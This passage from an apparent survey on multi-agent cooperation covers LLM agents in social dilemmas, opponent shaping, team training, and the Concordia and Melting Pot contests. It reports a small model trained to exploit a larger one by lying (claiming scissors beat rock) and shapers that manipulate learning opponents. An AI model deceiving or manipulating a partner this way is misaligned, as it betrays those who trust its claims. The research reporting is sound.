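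Similar patterns appeared in the other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to an opponent that always defected. In Split No-Comm, they earned 110 points per round with each other, about 86% of the maximum, while greedy agents earned 82.5. An untrained model told to play something like tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

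The researchers tested the method with parts removed, using three runs per test, and found that different parts mattered in different games. Without earlier versions as partners, agents in Split No-Comm fell to the greedy level. Without the comparison between games with the same seed, agents in Trust-and-Split learned almost nothing. Without the shaping term, but with earlier versions still as partners, agents became greedy in every run of every game. Varied partners were enough for cooperation in the work by Weis and colleagues, but those partners played random fixed strategies, which are probably more diverse than an agent's past versions.

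### A small model that exploits a larger one

A model can learn to exploit a cooperative partner. Piche and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 17 times its size, while keeping the larger model's weights fixed. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger one's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The larger model was running at its low reasoning setting and might have caught the lie at a higher one. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave a similar result.

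A new learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate with it. Training a new learner against the agent is a harder test than pairing the agent with a partner that is always greedy, but neither test can rule out that some other strategy would exploit the agent.

The method may need new settings for each model. When Olmo 3 7B, another open model, was trained with the settings chosen for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and produced malformed text. Training also takes much longer than with small networks. One run on an H100 GPU took about 6 hours in the prisoner's dilemma, 12 in Split No-Comm and 48 in Trust-and-Split, so eight Trust-and-Split runs take about 384 GPU-hours.

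### Shaping a language model while it learns

The partners in those tests either had fixed weights or were learning against an agent with fixed weights. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) asked whether one language model can steer another's training, as Shaper does with small networks. Language models usually lack the memory that Shaper carries between episodes, so they put each player's last move in the prompt, along with a count of how often each combination of moves had occurred, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3".

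The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and allowed it one token per move. Each trial ran five games in parallel, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent kept learning throughout the trial, as in Shaper's training. The table gives the average reward per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
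| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. The opponent could have secured an average of zero in this game by choosing at random, and an average of at least 1 in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting. Such large losses suggest that the shaper was skilful, but also that the opponent was a weak learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating itself. An ordinary learner with a similar summary in its prompt did not get these results, so the extra information alone doesn't explain them.

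Shaping helped both players in Stag Hunt, where their interests largely agree. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners ended up hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues got mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only after changing the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation earned the most. The same method can therefore lead to cooperation or exploitation, depending on the shaper's reward.

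Each shaper played the final games against the opponent it had trained with. The researchers also trained shapers against opponents that started out either more cooperative or less cooperative, and got similar results. They did not test a finished shaper on a new opponent.

### One reward for up to nine agents

Avalon-M1 extends joint training to larger groups but removes the conflict of interest. Its developer, General Reasoning, trained a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, give each a role and dismiss them. The agents share files and a message board and can read each other's full records. They all use the same weights and differ only in their instructions and records.

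Training works as follows:

1. Sixteen teams attempt the same task, each under a time limit.
2. The algorithm adds up all the rewards that a team's agents earned, and compares the total with those of the other teams.
3. Every token that any agent in a better team wrote becomes more likely, and every token from a worse team becomes less likely.

The algorithm doesn't estimate what each agent contributed, so an agent that did nothing useful in a winning team gets the same credit as the one that solved the task. This can still work because useful actions appear more often in winning teams, but it takes many attempts to average out luck. Zarov and colleagues used 3,200 team attempts per update at first (200 groups of sixteen teams) and up to 14,400 later (900 groups). They doubt that the method alone would be enough for hundreds of agents.

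Some of the reward targeted particular behaviour. Agents lost points for faulty tool calls, and teams lost points for hiring fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the benefit of hiring was not the only reason the model learned to hire. The time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, gave teams a reason to work in parallel.

Over 200 training steps on 147 kinds of task, the average score on 16 benchmarks, across single agents and teams of every tested size, rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. In software projects, the share of hires with a lead role also rose, from about 1% to 11%, and the lead usually wrote much of the code while others tested and reviewed it. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. All agents shared one reward, so an agent never had to give up reward to help a teammate.

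### Do nine agents beat one?

With eight hires, the trained model beat a single copy of itself on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. But the team also wrote more text, usually four to eight times as much. Zarov and colleagues therefore added two controls. In one, a single agent could not submit an answer until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the other, eight agents worked separately and a ninth copy chose the best answer. The table shows results for five benchmarks and the average across all 14 on which the developer ran both controls.

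| Benchmark | One agent | Team with eight hires | One agent, same number of tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **JobBench (professional work)** | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| **IMO-ProofBench Advanced (mathematics)** | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| **BrowseComp-Internal (search)** | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1 (software)** | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
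| **SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard (software)** | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| **Average of 14 benchmarks** | 52.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

Most of the team's advantage came from using more computation. On the benchmarks where the team beat a single agent, giving that agent the same number of tokens recovered about four-fifths of the gain. Teams did best on work they could divide, such as the tasks in JobBench. Separate agents did better on search, where at least one of eight attempts often succeeds and the selector can identify the right answer.

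The clearer benefit was speed. To write the same amount, the single agent took about three times as long as the team, and the eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long. These times were calculated from fixed writing speeds rather than measured, but the method was the same for all three.

Adding more agents did not always improve results. On the mathematics benchmark, teams with two hired specialists scored 43.7% and teams with four scored 45.2%, but teams with eight scored lower than both. On research and engineering tasks lasting up to 12 hours, teams with two or four specialists finished slightly ahead of a single agent, while those with eight did not. The share of working time spent on coordination rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight.

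All these results come from the developer. It did not train a comparison model using only single agents and the same amount of computation, so the experiment doesn't show whether training in teams produces a better model. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA developed from the same base model, did worse as a team than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, but it had not been trained with Avalon's tools.

### Cooperation outside the training tasks

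Training on a shared reward might make a model more cooperative in games where each player has its own payoff. Zarov and colleagues tested this at several points in training, using games the model had not been trained on.

In a Stag Hunt with eight players, at least six had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed, while hare guaranteed 4 tokens. As training went on, the share of stag choices fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. The agents wrote more often about the safety of hare and the risk that others wouldn't join in, but they did not use more self-interested language. Training may have taught the model to be cautious about others' choices, although it had always shared a reward with its teammates.

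If each player had independently chosen stag 56% of the time, six or more would have done so in only 24% of rounds, or about 0.7 rounds out of three. The actual number was twice as high, so the players' choices tended to match. Some groups probably kept cooperating while others stopped.

In a public goods game without punishment, players gave 49% of their tokens at step 50 of training, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. The first and last figures are about the same, so the test doesn't show an overall decline between those steps. Players started games generously at every stage of training. But from step 150 onwards, nobody gave anything in the final round in 71% of games, up from 23% at step 100. Nobody can respond to a defector after the last round, so an agent that plans ahead has less reason to give then.

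When the game included a punishment stage, giving stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Changing the rules therefore affected giving more than any change in the model did. This fits the earlier point that reciprocity works better in a large group when players can punish a defector directly.

Players also kept cooperating in a fishing game. They asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable catch, and the stock never ran out. But the players knew the sustainable catch, whereas agents in Commons Harvest have to learn how much they can take.

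In another game, players on two teams could spend tokens on themselves, their own team, all eight players or harming the other team. Spending on harm fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2% at steps 150 to 165, then rose to 10–12% near the end. Players spent most of the tokens no longer used for harm on themselves. The pool that helped all eight players never received more than 1%, so the drop in hostility did not lead the teams to cooperate with each other.

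In another scenario, two of eight crew members had to leave so that the other six had enough air. Fewer crew members left unnecessarily as training went on, but at step 200, two of 30 crews failed altogether. Both crews drew lots, which helped them coordinate but gave them no way to enforce the result. Most of those chosen refused to go, and nobody else volunteered.

The tests don't isolate the effect of the shared reward, because no comparison model received the same training with individual rewards instead. The changes could also come from longer reasoning or from the training tasks, which included betting and trading.

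### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest tested prompted agents with partners that their designers had not seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 event, which had 197 participants and 25 teams that submitted agents. Every agent used Gemma 2 9B with fixed weights, so teams with more money could not win by using a larger model. Contestants wrote only the surrounding code, which could store memories, do calculations and decide what to put in each prompt.

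The agents played in five text-based settings, in which a program called the game master described events and decided what happened after each action.

- In a reality show, contestants discussed strategy and then played small games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt.
- Friends with different preferences chose which pub to visit, and a pub could close unexpectedly.
- Two to four merchants haggled over prices.
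- Workers decided whether to strike for higher wages or keep working and earn that day's pay.
- The elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders and had to satisfy their own villagers too.

In some tests, copies of a submitted agent formed the majority and had to keep cooperating despite a minority of other players. In others, a single copy joined an established group and had to work out the group's customs. The final evaluation used 14 new scenarios, and the best agents then played with each other.

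The average score was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and in one the average was close to 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent, so most of the contestants' code improved scores little or lowered them.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings that required them to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline most in persuasion, while the worst agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The estimates for individual skills depend partly on the statistical model, because a setting can have more than one label. Haggling,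 for example, requires both negotiation and calculation.

Gemma 2 9B is a small model by 2026 standards, and it sometimes lost track of its goal or wrote irrelevant text, so the low scores may reflect the model's general limits as well as its ability to cooperate. Several contestants also said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that some of the code was overfitted to those scenarios.

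## Testing with unfamiliar partners and judging a claimed result

Agents that learn by playing each other can also overfit, because they learn their partners' habits along with the game. Suppose seven agents train together in Clean Up until two of them always clean and five always pick apples. The group earns a lot, but a picker placed with unfamiliar agents who don't clean will find no apples, and the training score doesn't measure this.

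### How Melting Pot tests agents

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes how Melting Pot tests agents, and Agapiou and colleagues later extended the method to more than 250 test scenarios. Each scenario combines a game with a background population of agents that the researchers keep out of training. Developers can train the agents under test, called the focal population, on the game with any method and for as long as they like, but these agents stop learning before the test.

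DeepMind deliberately gave the background agents different habits. It trained them by rewarding particular events in a game, such as eating an apple or hitting another player, then linked the resulting behaviours with short scripts. One background agent in Clean Up, for example, cleans only while others are cleaning.

If $m$ of the players in a scenario are focal agents, the result is their average return:

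$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{focal}} R_i$$

The background agents' returns don't count towards it.

As in the Concordia contest, focal agents are the majority in some scenarios (resident mode) and the minority in others (visitor mode). Leibo and colleagues explain this design with the example of a self-driving car company that can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. A universalisation test fills the whole group with copies of one focal agent to see what happens if everyone behaves as that agent does.

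These tests penalise a fixed division of labour. Each focal player is drawn at random, with replacement, from the trained agents. Seven draws from the Clean Up group above include no cleaner 9.5% of the time. Under universalisation, all seven players are pickers or all seven are cleaners, and in both cases the players eat little. Agents do better if they can switch jobs according to what the others are doing.

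The tests revealed weaknesses that did not show up in training scores. In grid versions of Stag Hunt and of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, agents with a shared reward did about as well in training as selfish agents. With unfamiliar partners, the shared-reward agents' scores fell closer to those of an agent that moves at random, because they had met only cooperators in training and defectors could exploit them.

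### What a score of 1 means

Returns differ greatly between games, so Melting Pot rescales them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $R$ is the focal agents' average return, and $R_{\text{worst}}$ and $R_{\text{best}}$ are the returns of the worst and best baselines in the same scenario. The best baseline is often an exploiter, an agent that trains directly on the test scenario to maximize its own reward.

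Suppose the worst baseline earns 10 apples per agent, the best earns 60 and a new method earns 85. The new method scores (85 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 1.5. If full cooperation would earn 300 apples per agent, it would score 5.8, and the new method earns only 28% of the apples possible. A score above 1 means the method beat the best baseline, which may itself have failed to cooperate. This can easily happen in social dilemmas because exploiters are selfish, and Leibo and colleagues report that exploiters failed for this reason in Clean Up and the open version of Commons Harvest. Advantage Alignment's score of 1.63 in Commons Harvest therefore doesn't show how close its agents came to full cooperation.

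Scores are also unstable when the baselines are close together. If the worst baseline earns 10 and the best earns 12, a method that earns 15 gets a score of 2.5. A method that scores 0.6 in three scenarios and 2.5 in a fourth averages just under 1.1, although it did worse than the best baseline in the first three.

### The Melting Pot contest

In 2023, a public contest applied this protocol to four games. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest attracted more than 600 participants. The table gives one of the public practice scenarios for each game.

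| Game | Players | Example of a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena** | 8 | Visit agents that cooperate until someone defects on them, then always defect |
| **Clean Up** | 7 | Visit a group that takes turns cleaning |
| **Allelopathic Harvest** | 16 | Visit a group that plants green berries |
| **Territory: Rooms** | 9 | Host an aggressive visitor |

In Allelopathic Harvest, berries ripen faster when more of the field is the same colour, but half the players prefer red and half prefer green. In Territory: Rooms, agents earn points by claiming walls and can permanently eliminate each other.

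The organisers tested the final entries of 23 teams on 51 unpublished scenarios, running 80 episodes per scenario for most entries. Eight teams scored above 1. In an earlier ten-day phase, the teams had seen their scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could adjust their agents, so the test was not entirely new to them. The organisers also ranked each team by the best of up to three entries.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game, without using learning, and refined the rules by watching how they performed. In Clean Up, its agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the rest became pickers. In Territory: Rooms, each focal agent began with a fixed series of turns and shots. Any neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a background agent, so the focal agents attacked it.

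Other teams that scored above 1 used learned agents. Some adjusted the rewards by hand for each game, for example by adding a reward for cleaning, while another combined a shared reward with value decomposition. Learned agents could beat the baselines, but hand-written rules got the best overall score. Trivedi and colleagues attribute this partly to the games' simple rules, and suggest that learning might have had the advantage in more complicated games.

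Many of the best teams did well at the background agents' expense, especially when they used hand-written rules. In one Territory game, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared the territory peacefully. In a Clean Up scenario, focal agents cleaned just long enough to get a reciprocating background agent to start, and then only ate. The top two teams also did very badly in some games and made up for it in others. Ranking teams separately in each game would have made it harder to offset bad results with good ones, and counting the background agents' returns in the scores would have discouraged attacks on them. The organisers drew similar lessons and planned to apply them in their next contest, Concordia.

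### What abilities the scores reveal

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025) reanalysed the contest to find out which abilities the scores reflected. The organisers had tagged each of the 51 scenarios with the cooperative skills it required. The researchers removed duplicate tags and kept the seven associated with lower scores: visiting another group, reciprocity, following conventions, cooperating with newcomers, forgiveness, teaching and acting under time pressure.

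For each entry, their model estimates an ability $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1 for each of the seven skills, and a base chance $\rho$ that stands in for any skill a scenario doesn't require. If a scenario requires $k$ of the seven, the predicted score is

$$\rho^{\,7-k} \prod_{j \text{ required}} \theta_j$$

These scores run from 0 to 1 across all results in the contest, so they are not the Melting Pot scores described above. The model multiplies the abilities on the assumption that strength in one can't make up for lacking another. The table compares one of the winning team's entries with an entry from Team 4. The last three rows follow from the formula and the estimates.

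| | Winning team | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Visiting another group** | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| **Reciprocity** | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| **Following conventions** | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| **Cooperating with newcomers** | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| **Base chance** | 0.837 | 0.806 |
| **Predicted score, no skill required** | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| **Predicted score, only visiting required** | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| **Predicted score, only reciprocity required** | 0.14 | 0.23 |

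The winner's entry does better as a visitor and in scenarios that require none of the skills, but worse in scenarios that require reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern across the entries. High-scoring entries tended to have a high base chance, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Several learned agents also had a high base chance, so the pattern wasn't limited to hand-written rules. The researchers conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation.

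This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Some of the skills were required in only a few scenarios, so the estimates for those skills are uncertain, and the model predicted several entries' results poorly. The researchers compared ability profiles only for entries where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. They also didn't account for which game each scenario used. The winner had different rules for each game, so a low estimate for reciprocity may partly mean that its rules were weak in the games where reciprocity mattered.

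### Training for unfamiliar partners

Researchers often use Overcooked and Hanabi to test agents with unfamiliar partners. All players in these games share one score, so a failure can't come from a conflict of interest, and the results show how well the agents coordinate.

In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve soup in a cramped kitchen and must divide the work without blocking each other. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play did much worse with people than with copies of themselves. Agents that had practised with a model of human play did better with people than the self-play agents did.

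Even without human data, training with a varied pool of partners can help an agent play with people. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained several self-play agents from different random seeds and saved a copy of each at several points in training, so the pool included both clumsy and skilled partners. A new agent trained with the whole pool scored higher with people than agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play.

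Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Self-play agents can give a hint a secret meaning, such as "a red hint means play your newest card". If another pair picks its colour for that message at random from the five, the two conventions match a fifth of the time. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the colours differently for each player during training, so no colour could carry a special meaning. Their agents did better with separately trained partners and with people. But a developer has to know which features are interchangeable, and shuffling can't teach an agent conventions that people already share.

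Changing the environment is another way to stop agents from relying on a routine. In 2025, Kunal Jha, Wilka Carvalho and colleagues trained pairs of agents by self-play across a vast number of generated Overcooked kitchens. Although the agents trained with only one kind of partner, they cooperated better with new partners, including people, than agents trained by rival methods. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Suárez, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that changed the tasks, maps and opponents all at once. The best entry scored four times as high as the organisers' baseline. Because everything changed together, the score doesn't show how well the agents handled unfamiliar opponents in particular.

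Some recent methods try to adapt to both teammates and opponents. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a single agent among a pool of varied policies and stores examples of how the others behave. During play, the agent looks up situations in which teammates did well or opponents did badly, and a second network uses these examples to adjust the agent's policy. The researchers report better results than earlier methods in Overcooked, Melting Pot and a StarCraft combat game, but these simulated benchmarks don't show how the agent would perform with people.

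A partner pool is harder to design when interests conflict, because the agent has to learn whom to trust as well as how to coordinate. One team in the Melting Pot contest trained its Allelopathic Harvest agents alongside random players, because agents that met only each other soon all planted red and forgot how to respond to players that didn't. Another team added the background agents from the public scenarios to its training and saw little improvement. When the team switched scenarios between episodes, the rewards varied so much that training became unstable.

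### A procedure for judging a scaling claim

Someone who reads that a method brings cooperation to larger groups or richer games can check the claim as follows.

1. Check that the dilemma is real at the size tested. A Schelling diagram shows whether agents still gain by defecting. *CoDreamer* (2024), a method in which agents communicate and learn to predict their environment, reports strong results on Melting Pot games, but it gave all agents the sum of the rewards and left out the scenarios with unfamiliar partners. The paper says so openly. Its results are evidence about coordination, not about resolving social dilemmas or adapting to strangers.
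2. Count the agents that learn, and the separate networks among them. Both numbers can be much smaller than the group, as in *SCoUT*'s battles.
3. Vary the group size, and tune every method again at each size. Settings chosen for seven agents may fail with 28 even if the method itself would work. Technical details can also decide a ranking. The simplest of three methods came last in the first Melting Pot tests and first in Agapiou and colleagues' tests, probably because it had gained a component that rescales rewards.
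4. Report every training run. If a method succeeds in only one run out of five, the best of ten runs will still be a success 89% of the time.
5. Add exploiters. Some should follow fixed greedy rules, and others should train against the finished agents. An exploiter that fails may simply have trained badly, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the agents are safe from exploitation.
6. Measure how the agents divide the returns, which can be as unequal as they were in Clean Up.
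7. State the compute, including the runs used for tuning. A method that had ten times as many attempts at finding good settings has an advantage that the final scores don't show.

For the sixth step, Leibo and colleagues use a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient. If $m$ agents have returns $r_i$, none of them negative, it is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |r_i - r_j|}{2m \sum_i r_i}$$

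It equals 1 when everyone earns the same. The paper gives its value as 0 when one agent gets everything, but the formula gives $1/m$ for $m$ agents, or 0.14 for seven. Comparisons between groups of different sizes need to allow for this.

### Applying the procedure to an invented example

Suppose researchers claim that three methods, A, B and C, each bring cooperation to 28 agents in a game like Commons Harvest. With seven agents, each method earned about 20 points per agent. The number of apples grows with the group, a Schelling diagram confirms the dilemma at both sizes, and every agent learns with its own network. The researchers retuned all three methods for 28 agents. To test for exploitation, they retrained one agent for its own reward while the other 27 stayed fixed. All the numbers are invented.

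| 28 agents | Selfish learners | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total return in each of five runs** | 115, 110, 105, 120, 110 | 840, 110, 90, 780, 80 | 500, 470, 520, 490, 520 | 610, 590, 640, 600, 560 |
| **Best run** | 120 | 840 | 520 | 640 |
| **Average total** | 112 | 380 | 500 | 600 |
| **Average per agent** | 4.0 | 13.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| **Poorest agent** | 3.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
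| **Exploiter's return** | — | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| **GPU-hours, including tuning** | 500 | 600 | 2,400 | 600 |

Three of A's five runs did no better than the average for selfish learners, so A is unreliable. Reporting only the best run would hide this and make A the winner, with 840 points. A's average is 380, with a standard error of about 176, so five runs are too few to tell whether A is worse than B on average.

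C has the highest average total return, at 600 points. In its fourth run, however, nearly all of the points went to eight agents, who earned 72 each. The other 20 earned 1.2 each, which gives an equality of 0.33. Those 20 would have been better off among selfish learners, who averaged 4 points. They also have a strong reason to defect, since the exploiter earned 60.

B has the strongest evidence of cooperation, though it has neither the best run nor the highest average. All five of its runs gave similar totals, even the poorest agent earned 15 points, and the exploiter earned only 14, so no agent would have gained by copying it. The table supports the claim that B can sustain cooperation among 28 agents. But B used four times as much compute as A or C, so to show that B is the better method, the researchers would have to rerun the comparison with the same compute for all three.
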